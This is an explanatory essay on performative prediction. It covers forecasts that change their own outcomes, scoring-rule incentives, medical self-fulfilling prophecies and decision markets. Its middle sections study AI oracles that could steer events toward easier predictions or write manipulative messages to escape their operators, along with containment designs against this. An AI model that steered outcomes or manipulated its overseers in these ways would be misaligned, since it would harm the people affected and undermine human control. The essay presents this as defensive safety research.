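Suppose the station announced 40% on Monday and the bridge jammed, an error of +0.6. It announced 60% on Tuesday and the bridge stayed clear, an error of −0.6. For each possible Wednesday forecast, the sceptic adds up the past errors, weighting each by 1 minus the distance between that day's forecast and the possible one. At 0% the total is 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12, so he would bet on a jam. At 100% it is −0.12, so he would bet against one. At 50% the weighted errors cancel, so the station announces 50%.

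Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, describe the method as bookkeeping, because it corrects past mistakes instead of looking ahead. Their proof that it works is short. Let *E* be the total error so far on some test, and *e* the error that the next forecast adds. The square of the new total is

(*E* + *e*)² = *E*² + 2*Ee* + *e*².

The forecaster chooses her forecast so that the middle term can't be positive, whatever happens. Each forecast therefore adds at most *e*² to the squared total, and *e*² is no more than 1. After *T* forecasts the total error is at most √*T*, so the average error is at most 1/√*T*, which is at most one percentage point after 10,000 forecasts.

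The value of a guarantee like this depends on the test. If the only test is whether the forecasts add up to the right number of jams, a station following the method announces 100% if the bridge jammed yesterday and 0% if it didn't. The total is never off by more than one jam. But with the navigation app in use, a forecast of 100% clears the bridge and a forecast of 0% fills it, so the station is wrong on nine mornings in ten.

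With a better test, the forecasts are more sensible. Vovk and colleagues tried a version that compares nearby forecasts on 1,000 random zeros and ones, followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. During the random part, its forecasts were almost the same as those from Laplace's rule, which gives roughly the proportion of ones so far. When the zeros began, the defensive forecasts fell fairly quickly, whereas Laplace's rule would still give about 25% after all 1,000 zeros. When the ones began, the defensive forecasts rose again but stayed around 50% for a while.

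### Perdomo's theorem

So far the forecaster has had to update her method after every outcome. Perdomo showed how to turn such a method into a fixed rule for forecasting new cases. Suppose a school district predicts each pupil's chance of graduating, and counsellors give extra help to pupils whose forecast is below a threshold. Perdomo's theorem makes the following assumptions.

- Each pupil's characteristics *x*, such as grades and attendance, come from a population that the forecasts don't change.
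- The outcome *y* is a number from 0 to 1 (here, 1 for graduating and 0 for not). Its chances depend only on *x* and the forecast *p* announced for that pupil. The forecaster doesn't know how they depend on *p*, but the relationship stays the same.
- Someone has chosen a finite set of tests in advance. Each test is a function *c*(*x*, *p*) with values from −1 to 1. For example, a test that equals 1 for girls and 0 for boys checks whether the forecasts for girls are right on average.

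A rule passes a test if the average of *c*(*x*, *p*)(*p* − *y*) is close to zero, where *y* is the outcome that follows the announced forecast. Perdomo gets such a rule by reducing the problem to one already solved by online methods, which forecast one case at a time.

1. Take an online method that keeps its total error on every test below some bound *R*(*n*) after *n* forecasts, whatever the outcomes are.
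2. Use it on *n* real pupils in turn, announcing each forecast and updating the method after each outcome. Save the rule that it used for each pupil.
3. For each new pupil, pick one of the *n* saved rules at random and announce its forecast.

If there are *m* tests, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the average error on every one of them is at most

*R*(*n*)/*n* + 4√((ln *m* + ln(1/*δ*))/*n*).

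The first term is the online method's average error. The second allows for chance in which pupils took part. With defensive forecasting, *R*(*n*) is √(*mn*), so the first term is √(*m*/*n*) and the whole bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. For ten tests and 95% confidence, the bound is about 12 percentage points after 10,000 pupils and 1.2 points after a million. No method can improve on this rate in general, because it applies even to estimating the bias of an ordinary coin, whose flips don't depend on any forecast.

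The counsellors' threshold makes the reaction function jump, so the 1954 proofs would not apply. Earlier methods for learning this kind of forecast also assumed that outcomes change gradually as forecasts change. Perdomo doesn't need that assumption because the online method already works against an opponent who sees each forecast and picks the worst outcome, which is a much harder case than a reaction function with a jump. For defensive forecasting to work, only the tests have to be continuous in *p*. For the navigation app, this means the station ends up mixing forecasts just below and just above 50%.

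The theorem rebuts Morgenstern's claim that a public forecast can always defeat itself, at least when there are many similar cases. It helps much less with rare events. With a single test and only a hundred elections to learn from, the formula allows an error of 79 percentage points. The theorem also doesn't cover cases where a forecast for one pupil changes another pupil's result. The district can learn how pupils react only by announcing forecasts to real pupils, including the poor early ones.

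### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

Researchers on performative prediction judge a forecasting rule by one of two standards, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) compares. A rule is performatively stable if no other rule would have a lower average error on the outcomes this rule produces. It is performatively optimal if no other rule would have a lower average error when each is judged on the outcomes it would itself produce.

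The bridge where drivers react gradually shows the difference. Its chance of a jam is 0.9 − 0.6*p*, so under the Brier score the only stable forecast is the fixed point, 56.25%. But the average score for announcing *p* works out as

2.2*p*² − 2.4*p* + 0.9,

which is lowest when *p* is about 54.5%. That forecast produces a true chance of 57.3%, so the optimal forecast is slightly false. The improvement here is tiny, from 0.2461 to 0.2455, but it means that a forecaster who cares only about her score has a reason to misreport.

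Kehrenberg and colleagues note that in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other, and that stability is much easier to check. You can check it using only the outcomes that the current rule has produced, but to check optimality you have to know what would have happened under every alternative.

For yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, Perdomo proves that calibration leads to stability, provided the calibration tests involve the rule's own forecasts and those of every alternative. If the rule passes those tests, its average error and each alternative's are what they would be if each outcome had been drawn with the probability the rule announced. No alternative can then do better on those outcomes, because the Brier score is proper. But this doesn't make the rule optimal, because an alternative might have produced outcomes that were easier to predict.

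### When calibrated forecasts are useless

Suppose people believe whatever a newspaper prints about a bank, so the chance of a run always equals the announced chance, or *g*(*p*) = *p*. If the newspaper announces 50% for every such bank, half of them suffer runs. The forecasts are then perfectly calibrated but no more informative than a coin toss, with a Brier score of 0.25. Announcing 0% or 100% would have been right every time, with a score of 0.

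Perdomo's stronger example shows that sometimes no calibrated forecast is informative, so choosing the most informative one doesn't always fix this. In the example, the true chance is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is at most 50%, and one point below it when the forecast is higher.

| Announced chance | True chance | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.01 |
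| 50% | 51% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 99% | 0.01 |

No single forecast is exactly right, but a forecaster can come as close as she likes to passing every continuous test by tossing a coin to choose between announcing 50% and a figure very slightly above it, because the errors cancel. Her average score is then about 0.25, almost the worst possible here. Announcing 0% or 100% would score 0.01, but would be off by one percentage point every time. So a forecaster who insists on calibration errors smaller than one percentage point has to give the least informative forecast available.

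Calibrated forecasts can also be uninformative when nobody reacts to them, as when a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. In that case, a good remedy is to require the forecaster to also match the best available competitor. Perdomo and Recht show that a defensive forecaster who hears the forecasts of *N* experts can keep her average Brier score within ln(*N*)/(2*T*) of the best expert's after *T* forecasts. With ten experts and 1,000 forecasts, the gap is at most about 0.001. This holds even though she can't know in advance whether any of the experts is good.

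The remedy doesn't help with the bank, because it scores every expert on the outcomes that followed the newspaper's forecasts. If the newspaper prints 50% and half the banks suffer runs, an expert who says 0% every time gets a poor score of 0.5. But if the newspaper had printed that expert's forecast, there would have been no runs and the expert would have been right every time.

A forecast can get the best possible score for accuracy without being the best forecast to publish. If depositors believe a newspaper's forecast about their bank, announcing a 0% chance of failure saves the bank and announcing a 100% chance ruins it, so both forecasts turn out to be equally accurate.

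### Medical predictions that come true and do harm

Hospitals face a similar problem. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes models that predict whether a patient will die. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because a model predicts that a patient is unlikely to survive, the patient may die as a result, and the prediction then looks correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) argues that a model can harm patients in this way while remaining accurate.

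Suppose a hospital treats two equally large groups of patients. With treatment, 80% of the first group and 40% of the second survive. A model learns these rates, and the hospital then stops treating anyone whose forecast chance of survival is below 50%. Without treatment, only 10% of the second group survive.

| | Forecast for second group | Second group's survival | Average Brier score, both groups |
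|---|---|---|---|
| Before the hospital uses the model | 40% | 40% | 0.20 |
| After it starts using the model | 40% | 10% | 0.17 |
| After it retrains the model on the new data | 10% | 10% | 0.125 |

For every 100 patients in the second group, 30 more die, but the model's score improves because their deaths are easier to predict. The model still ranks the patients correctly. The hospital might notice that the 40% forecast was too high, but retraining the model on the new data would make things worse. The model would then be perfectly calibrated, and its forecast of 10% would seem to confirm that treating these patients was futile.

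A helpful model can also fail a calibration test. Fybish and Susnjak's other example is a model that predicts which patients will have to return to hospital soon after discharge. Suppose it gives some patients a 40% chance of returning, nurses visit those patients at home, and only 15% return. The model now looks badly miscalibrated because the visits worked. If it had stayed calibrated after the hospital began using it, patients with each forecast would have returned at the same rate as before, and the visits would have achieved nothing on average for any of those groups.

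*We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) argues that the people who build, use and regulate such systems have new responsibilities that researchers have paid little attention to. At the very least, a hospital shouldn't treat a good calibration record as evidence that a model helps patients. To find out whether it does, the hospital has to compare how patients fare when doctors use the model and when they don't.

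## Stopping a forecaster from steering events

The hospital's model scored better after more patients died, although nobody had built it to do harm. A forecaster that aims for the best possible score might cause such results on purpose, because it can raise its score by making events easier to predict as well as by describing them truthfully.

On the bridge where drivers react gradually, announcing a probability *p* of a jam makes the actual chance of a jam *g* = 0.9 − 0.6*p*. The only forecast that stays true once announced is 56.25%, but a forecast of 54.5% gets a slightly better expected Brier score. Splitting the expected penalty into two parts shows why.

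| Announced | True chance | Penalty for a false figure, (*p* − *g*)² | Penalty for an uncertain event, *g*(1 − *g*) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56.25% | 56.25% | 0 | 0.24609 | 0.24609 |
| 54.5% | 57.3% | 0.00074 | 0.24471 | 0.24545 |

A slightly low forecast attracts a few more drivers, so jams become more common and a little easier to predict. The station gains almost twice as much from this as it loses by giving a false figure.

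A forecaster scored on accuracy can distort its forecast greatly when the forecast helps to make itself true. Suppose donors to a theatre's fundraising appeal like to back a likely success, so that the appeal succeeds with chance 0.3 + 0.5*p*, where *p* is the forecast probability of success. The self-consistent forecast is 60%, but the expected squared-error penalty is 0.3 − 0.1*p*, which is lowest at *p* = 1. The best-scoring forecast is therefore 100%, even though the appeal would then fail one time in five.

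At the bank where a newspaper could truthfully print a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run, the result is worse.

| Announced chance of a run | True chance | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Software built only to minimize its Brier score would announce a 100% chance of a run, which would ruin the bank about 19 times in 20. Requiring a self-consistent forecast wouldn't be enough to save the bank, because 10% and 90% are both self-consistent and have the same expected penalty.

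### Why a better scoring rule doesn't solve the problem

A little calculus shows where the honest forecast loses out. As *p* rises, the expected Brier penalty changes at the rate

2(*p* − *g*) + *g*′(1 − 2*p*),

where *g*′ is the slope of the reaction function. The first term pushes the forecast towards the true chance. The second rewards the forecaster for moving the event away from even odds. At a self-consistent forecast the first term is zero, but the second is zero only if the forecast is 50% or the reaction function is flat there.

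Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem. For any such rule and any forecast strictly between 0% and 100%, there is a reaction function that makes that forecast the only self-consistent one, yet some other forecast scores better. This can happen even when people's reactions dampen the forecast's influence, so that a ten-point change in the forecast moves the true chance by less than ten points. They also show that for a smooth reaction function drawn at random, under fairly mild conditions, the chance that the best-scoring forecast is self-consistent is zero, leaving aside forecasts of 0% and 100%.

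If the slope of the reaction function is never steeper than *L*, the best-scoring forecast under the Brier rule misses the true chance by at most *L* times the forecast's distance from 50%. On the bridge, *L* is 0.6 and the forecast is 4.5 points from 50%, so the error can be at most 2.7 points, which is exactly the station's error. If *L* is below 1, the best-scoring forecast also differs from the self-consistent one by at most *L*/(1 − *L*) times that same distance from 50%. For the bridge, this limit is 6.8 points and the actual difference is 1.7.

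For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that guarantee an error as small as you like. They prove that any such rule must penalize mistakes vastly more at some probabilities than at others, which they compare to offering an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents for accuracy near 50%. No rule can guarantee such a small error when there are three possible outcomes.

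They also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, using 948 randomly generated reaction functions. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.10 away from the true probabilities, measured as the straight-line distance between two points whose coordinates are the five probabilities. These were toy examples, so we can't infer from them how large a real forecaster's error would be, but they show that it needn't be negligible.

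### Grading only the answers that nobody reads

If the trouble comes from grading a forecast that has changed the event, one remedy is to grade only forecasts that couldn't have changed it. Armstrong and O'Rourke's *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) proposes a "counterfactual oracle" that does this. The paper assumes an oracle clever enough to write a message that would persuade its readers to release it from their control. For each question, the operators do the following.

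1. They let the oracle produce an answer, and a random draw decides whether to hide it.
2. Usually the draw doesn't hide it. The operators switch the oracle off with no reward, and only then read the answer.
3. Occasionally the draw hides the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automatic system waits for the event and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule.

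A hidden answer can't change the event, so proper scoring rules work as usual again. The oracle does best by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody reads its answer. It gains nothing from a manipulative message, because it is rewarded only for answers that nobody sees.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If the prediction stayed hidden, the companies earned from 0 to 25. If investors and customers saw it, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the prediction. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network learned only from cases where its prediction stayed hidden, and its error in those cases fell to zero. Its published predictions remained wrong, because each company then earned 30% more than forecast. The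 self-consistent forecast for the company in the example, which would have come true when published, was 10.5.

The bridge has the same problem in reverse. If it jams on 90% of mornings without a forecast, a counterfactual oracle puts the chance of a jam at 90%, but once the station announces that figure, the true chance is 36%. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer describes the wrong world. The answer assumes that nobody will read it, which anyone reading it knows is false. *Contest*, which offered $1,000 for good questions to put to these oracles, concedes that the answer may be about "another world, that we don't inhabit".

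The objection is right if you want to know what will happen, but sometimes you want to know what would happen if nobody acted. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that we want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true when we ask about future risks. A city deciding whether to send traffic police to the bridge can use the 90%, as long as it understands that the figure assumes nobody acts. For the height of a river that nobody controls, the two questions have the same answer.

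Training under this design is also slow. If the draw hides one answer in a hundred, the oracle learns from only one question in a hundred, and the operators never see the answer to that question. They also have to make sure someone finds out what happens when an answer is hidden. If they ask whether a medical treatment works, for example, someone must test the treatment even without seeing the oracle's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes an oracle that works out its answer in an imagined world where the erasure happens, so no real answers have to be hidden. But the oracle's model of that world has to be right, and there are no real erasures to check it against.

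The operators must not ask another oracle the same question after an erasure. If they did, the first oracle could foresee it, and would then predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Rubi and Johannes, in a post on how oracles might generalise from their training, think operators would find this rule hard to keep because they would want an answer to every question and might ask again in different words.

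Rubi and Johannes also describe two companies that each ask their own counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its own forecast but people still saw the other one. Similarly, if two radio stations used such oracles for the bridge, drivers would still hear the second station's forecast when the first's stayed hidden, so the first oracle would predict their reaction to the second forecast. The two forecasts are consistent only if both are 56.25%.

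For the bank, two such oracles could agree on 10%, 60% or 90%, so there are again several self-consistent forecasts. Rubi and Johannes say that such oracles can settle only on self-consistent forecasts, but the two could also settle on different forecasts. On the bridge where drivers react very strongly between 40% and 60%, one oracle could forecast 10% and the other 90%. Each forecast would be right if drivers heard only the other one that morning.

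### Letting the oracle choose from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the answers to a short list. A "yes" or "no" is too short to carry a persuasive message. If the operators need a longer list, they have to estimate how short a harmful message could be and keep every answer shorter than that.

The oracle's reward must depend only on the current answer. Otherwise, the oracle could gain by spreading a harmful message over several answers. Combining oracles creates a similar danger. Suppose the operators are sure that all 32 possible five-bit messages are safe. If two oracles each supply half of an answer in five bits, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and nobody has shown that all of them are safe. The operators can avoid this danger by grading the first oracle before they consult the second, but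 only if they can grade half an answer on its own.

The design can handle some questions that would otherwise be hard to score. For example, a foundation could ask the oracle which of several research projects to support. It would fund the oracle's pick and another project chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its pick turned out.

An oracle can still steer events when it must choose from a short list of answers. Suppose the bank has a 30% chance of a run if nobody makes a forecast, and the oracle may answer only "run" or "no run". If depositors treat these answers as forecasts of 100% and 0%, "run" will be right 94.6% of the time and "no run" 91.9% of the time, so an oracle that maximizes its chance of being right will say "run".

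Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions whose answers don't depend on whether anyone hears them, or questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives one. The question of whether there will be a run on a bank fails this test, because the best answer changes from "no run" to "run" if the oracle speaks. But to apply the test, someone has to know roughly how depositors would react.

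### Whether training would teach a system to steer

The forecaster described so far chooses its answers for their effect on its score. Whether a trained system would do this depends on how its developers train it.

Suppose developers train a forecaster only on records of past events that its answers couldn't have influenced. Rubi and Johannes point out that two kinds of system, which they call consequence-aware and consequence-blind, would do equally well in this training. The first takes account of how its answer will change the world, and the second ignores this. The records contain no case in which the two would give different answers, so good results in training don't show which one the developers have built. The difference appears only when people start acting on the answers.

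Rubi and Johannes thought a forecaster would be safest if it ignored all consequences of its predictions, but they considered this unlikely to arise by default and knew of no way to make it more likely. They thought it more plausible that a system would care only about its current prediction and not about how that prediction affects later ones. That would rule out long-term schemes, but the newspaper's software could still ruin the bank with a single prediction.

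The training method matters more if training continues after people start using the forecasts. Suppose the software tries different forecasts and repeats those that score well. At the bank, it would eventually settle on announcing a 100% chance of a run, because that forecast scores best. Its reward would depend on the runs it caused, even though nobody had told it to cause them.

Suppose instead that after each outcome, the developers adjust the forecast as if the outcome would have been the same whatever the forecast. This removes the term *g*′(1 − 2*p*) from the formula for how the penalty changes, leaving 2(*p* − *g*). The adjustments then stop only when the forecast equals the true chance. Machine-learning researchers call this a stop-gradient, because the training signal (the gradient) can't pass through the forecast's effect on the world. *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*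 finds that the only equilibria are self-consistent forecasts, and Oesterheld and colleagues get similar results for several related methods.

On the bridge, small adjustments of this kind bring the forecast to 56.25% rather than 54.5%. At the bank, any starting forecast below 60% moves to 10%, and any above 60% moves to 90%. An arbitrary starting point therefore decides whether the bank is likely to fail, even though the software doesn't select between these outcomes to improve its score. So blocked feedback is safest when there is only one self-consistent forecast and that forecast is harmless.

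Developers can also undo the protection by accident. Suppose they train ten versions of the software with blocked feedback, try each at a different bank of this kind, and keep the one that scores best. If one version happens to announce 100% every time, they will probably keep it, and so select for steering even though no version learned to steer.

### Reporting a range fixed by a rule

Heitzig thinks it is acceptable for an oracle to influence events, since people consult one because they want its answer to affect what they do. He worries about an oracle that has several true answers and can pick whichever suits it. To prevent this, he proposes having the oracle report a set of probabilities and fixing in advance the rule for finding that set.

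In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if the oracle announced them. If it refused to answer, the chance would be 40%. The 80% forecast is unstable, because an oracle that starts slightly below it and repeatedly corrects for the effect of announcing its forecast ends at 10%, while one that starts slightly above it ends at 90%.

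Requiring the true chance to fall inside the set the oracle announces still leaves the oracle a choice, because a set containing only 10% meets the requirement and so does one containing only 90%. The range from 0% to 100% also meets it but gives the founder no information.

Heitzig therefore imposes a stricter condition. The announced set must contain every chance that could result if a reader narrowed the set to any part of it and acted on that part, and it must contain no other values. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that at least one set meets this condition and that one such set is contained in all the others. The oracle reports that smallest set.

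You can build the founder's set one figure at a time. Refusing to answer produces a chance of 40%, so 40% must be in the set. A reader could then act on 40% alone, which would make the chance 31%, so 31% must be in the set too. Repeating this step adds 23%, 17%, 14% and 12%, and the figures approach 10%. If the oracle may report only unbroken ranges, its answer is "10% to 40%".

Heitzig proves that the answer always has this form under two conditions.

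- When the oracle announces a single figure, a higher figure never lowers the true chance, and the true chance never jumps.
- Announcing a range never produces a chance outside the range of chances that the individual figures in it would produce.

The smallest range then runs from the chance without an answer to the self-consistent forecast that repeated correction would reach from there.

His detailed version of the example breaks the second condition, because ambiguity unsettles the founder and pulls the chance back towards 40%. If the oracle may report any set, the smallest one contains everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%. But the range from 10% to 40% still works, because announcing it leads to a chance of about 22%. If the founder worked this out and told her investors "22%", the chance would fall to about 17%, which is still in the range.

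The founder doesn't learn from this answer that a forecast of 90% would also have come true. Heitzig offers another rule that includes every self-consistent figure, but under it she would get "10% to 90%", a range too wide to be much use. People also have to choose between the two rules, though they can do so before anyone asks a question.

The method can discard information even when only one forecast would stay true, leaving the oracle nothing to choose. In the bridge example, that forecast is 56.25%. The theorem doesn't apply there because higher forecasts lower the chance of a jam, but the smallest range still exists. It is 36% to 90% if drivers react to a range as they would to some figure within it. If the station could solve one equation to find the 56.25% figure, it would do much better to announce that instead.

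The oracle must also estimate how people would react to many answers it never gives. It can check these estimates only against the outcome that follows the answer it publishes. Heitzig lists this as an open problem, and it could matter as much as the choice of rule, since a wrong reaction function gives a wrong range.

### How Scientist AI divides the work

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system, Scientist AI, that keeps single forecasts but leaves the choice between them to a separate program, the Scaffold. A Predictor estimates probabilities, and the Scaffold decides what to publish.

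The Predictor learns from a fixed set of records. Most of them document that somebody made a claim, not that the claim is true, so the Predictor learns to explain what people say instead of imitating it. Developers must not reward it for anything that happens because of its forecasts, or choose between versions by how well each version's forecasts turn out after release. They may add what happened after release to the records for a later round of training, but only as ordinary facts about the past.

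The Predictor can still estimate the effects of its own answers. The Scaffold can query it for the chance of a run if 30% were published. The answers trace out the reaction function, and the Scaffold looks for a forecast that would remain true once published. If there are several, it picks one by written criteria that outsiders can audit, such as the lowest predicted harm. If there are none, it can pick the forecast with the smallest error. It can also publish nothing, which would be better for the bridge where an app diverts everyone at 50%, because the smallest error there would be 40 percentage points. The Scaffold withholds any answer that the Predictor estimates would be much more dangerous than silence.

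Another of their examples shows why making every forecast self-consistent isn't enough to stop a forecaster from steering events. A counter moves one step left or right at a time. If the forecaster announces a chance between 25% and 75% that the next step will be to the right, that becomes the true chance. Suppose the forecaster says 75% whenever the counter is to the left of some target and 25% whenever it is to the right. Every forecast is correct, but the counter tends to move towards the target.

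Bengio and colleagues want training to treat futures alike if nothing known in advance distinguishes them. In the example, left and right are mirror images around zero. A forecaster that treats the two directions alike can't pull the counter towards +10 from every position, because it would have to pull equally towards −10. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could still pull the counter towards zero, which is its own mirror image.

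They also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Suppose, for illustration, that at most one in a million randomly initialised Predictors is dangerous at any given level of error, and that training makes dangerous ones at most 100 times more common at each level. The chance of ending up with a dangerous one is then at most one in ten thousand. The proof follows easily from its assumptions, but the argument that the real numbers are small is informal. It assumes that serious harm would need many coordinated errors, which are unlikely to arise by accident if nothing in training rewards them. The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or several Predictors that influence one another.

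### One bank under every design

The designs give very different answers about the bank that has a 30% chance of a run if nobody makes a forecast.

| Design | Announcement | Chance of a run afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster with the best Brier score | 100% | 94.6% |
| Low-bandwidth oracle | "Run" | 94.6% |
| Counterfactual oracle | 30% | 24.6% |
| Blocked feedback, starting below 60% | 10% | 10% |
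| Blocked feedback, starting above 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Heitzig's smallest range | 10% to 30% | Between 10% and 30% |
| Scaffold that prefers less harm | 10% | 10% |

The Scaffold gets the best result here, but it does so by steering. Publishing 90% would have been just as truthful, and it publishes 10% because somebody wrote a rule against bank runs. Heitzig suggests replacing this step with his own rule, which leaves the system nothing to choose. That neutrality seems hard to justify for the bank, because almost everybody prefers a solvent bank.

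The founder's case is less clear. A 90% forecast of success would help her, but it would also draw in investors who lose their money one time in ten, and it might take funding from a better company. Whoever writes the Scaffold's criteria has to decide which people's losses to count.

Depositors may also learn that the Scaffold favors reassuring forecasts and start to discount them. This would change the reaction function, and a forecast of 10% might no longer be self-consistent. The Scaffold therefore has to base its forecasts on how people react when they know how it selects them.

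## Forecasting what each available choice would lead to

A decision maker usually wants an oracle to forecast not only what will happen, but what would happen under each action she might take. A set of forecasts with one for each action is a conditional forecast. For example, an official deciding whether to rescue a bank needs to know how likely the bank is to fail if she rescues it and if she doesn't. Boeken and colleagues cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which forecasts average global temperatures under several scenarios for air pollution.

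### When fixing the action removes the loop

A conditional forecast can be right about the bridge with the navigation app, although no single forecast could be. The chance of a jam is 90% if the app doesn't divert drivers and 10% if it does, and both figures stay true however the app responds to them.

Boeken and colleagues describe such cases with a causal model, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. One arrow runs from the forecast *F* to the action *A*, and another from the action to the outcome *Y*. If these are the only arrows, the forecast can't influence the outcome once the action is fixed, so

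*P*(*Y* | *A*, do(*F*)) = *P*(*Y* | *A*),

where do(*F*) means that somebody announces *F*. They call such a target forecast-invariant. It has exactly one correct conditional forecast.

The loop returns if the forecast can affect the outcome other than through the chosen action. Suppose a newspaper reports that a bank has a 5% chance of a run if the government guarantees deposits and a 60% chance if it doesn't. Depositors who read the second figure may withdraw their money before the government decides. Boeken and colleagues prove that if you know only which things can influence which, you can't be sure a correct forecast exists unless fixing the action blocks every route from the forecast to the outcome. If it doesn't, a correct forecast may still exist, but you have to check the reaction function, as with an ordinary forecast.

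You can block a second route by adding conditions, for example by forecasting the chance of failure given both a guarantee and a certain level of withdrawals. But the official can't choose how much people withdraw, so the extra condition makes the forecast less useful to her.

Public forecasts can often affect outcomes in other ways. On the betting site Polymarket, the odds that Joe Biden would withdraw from the 2024 presidential race rose from about 19% before his debate on 27 June to around 50% by the next day. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that such odds become part of the environment in which people decide, though the evidence can't show whether the odds hastened his withdrawal.

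A forecast can also influence its own outcome when the list of actions is vague. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, imagines a professor who asks how lunch would turn out at each nearby restaurant, without saying what she would order. If the forecaster predicts that she won't enjoy lunch at one of them, she may order something cheap there and help the forecast come true. She could avoid this by listing every dish instead. With Hudson's proposed scoring system, she could search the list by repeatedly choosing between two halves of it, so 1,000 meals would take about ten comparisons.

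### Forecasts that nobody grades

Suppose a theatre manager will stage whichever of two plays a forecaster says is more likely to sell out. The true chances are 50% for the comedy and 25% for the tragedy. The forecaster receives a Brier penalty for her forecast about the staged play, and nobody can grade her other forecast.

| Forecast for the comedy | Forecast for the tragedy | Play staged | Expected penalty |
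|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | Comedy | 0.25 |
| 20% | 25% | Tragedy | 0.1875 |

The forecaster does better by lying about the comedy, because the tragedy is easier to predict. Only one of her forecasts is checked, and it is exactly right, so her record looks perfect.

The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm published an example with these probabilities in 2010. They proved that no symmetric scoring rule solves the problem if the decision maker always picks the option with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so nobody has to specify how good or bad each one is.

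If the manager might respond to forecasts in stranger ways, even the forecast for the chosen play can be false. Suppose the manager stages the tragedy only when its forecast is exactly 30%. A forecaster who says 30% gets an expected penalty of 0.19, which is lower than the 0.25 for an honest forecast. Boeken and colleagues use this kind of case to prove that no ordinary scoring rule, except trivial ones, guarantees honesty when the decision maker could choose in any way at all.

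In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price serves as a forecast. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, with a separate market for each possible action. The decision maker compares the prices, picks an action and cancels all trades in the other markets. Hanson calls government by such markets "futarchy".

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager who uses two of these markets to choose between developers. The prices imply that developer A has a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert thinks the true figures are 70% and 80%. She is paid only for improving the forecast for the developer who is hired, so she earns nothing if the manager hires B, whose forecast was already right. If she corrects A's forecast to 70% and pushes B's below that,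 the manager hires A and she earns a reward, but the project is less likely to finish on time.

She has no stake in either developer and knows the true chances, but she gains by causing a bad decision. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites Othman and Sandholm's work on this kind of manipulation and still calls using markets to make decisions "a hard problem".

### Sometimes choosing at random

Chen and colleagues found a way to reward honest forecasts. After the market closes, the manager picks a developer by a random draw that gives each of them some chance. She then divides the experts' scores by the chance that her chosen developer had. If A had a 5% chance, forecasts about A are graded only one time in twenty, but their scores are multiplied by twenty. On average, experts earn the same for each forecast as they would if she always graded it, so they gain nothing by influencing her choice.

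They also prove that a market can't give every expert a strict incentive to be honest unless every action has some chance of being chosen. If the manager will never hire A, two experts who disagree only about A expect the same payment for any given report, so no payment rule can make each of them expect strictly more from reporting her own view.

The manager therefore has to hire the worse developer occasionally, and making this rarer raises the amount she might owe. Suppose she could owe the experts at most $1,000 before dividing by the chance of the hire she made. With a 5% chance for the less likely developer, she needs a budget of $20,000, and with a 1% chance she needs $100,000. Chen and colleagues concede that her promise wouldn't be credible, because managers prefer to hire faster developers. A government's promise to pick a disastrous policy one time in a hundred would be even harder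 to believe.

Two other designs let the decision maker always pick the option that looks best. In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), people report at the same time without seeing one another's reports, so they can't be sure which decision will follow. This uncertainty replaces the random draw. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes asking experts to forecast an observable stand-in for the consequences of each action, so that their scores don't depend on the decision. The quality of the decision is then limited by how well the stand-in reflects those consequences.

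### Paying for good results

The theatre manager could pay the forecaster for ticket sales instead of accuracy. If the forecaster gets $100 whenever the chosen play sells out, she wants the manager to stage the comedy. But she could get it staged by forecasting 99% for the comedy as easily as by forecasting 50%.

Boeken and colleagues also show how to get an accurate figure. Suppose the manager knows that the two plays' chances differ by more than 20 percentage points, but not which is better. She can then add a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Before the bonus, the forecaster earns $50 on average if the manager stages the comedy and $25 if she stages the tragedy, or at most $45 with the bonus. The forecaster therefore wants the manager to choose the comedy, and gets the largest bonus by forecasting 50%. However, the manager has to put a value on every outcome, which is easy for ticket sales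 but hard for most public decisions.

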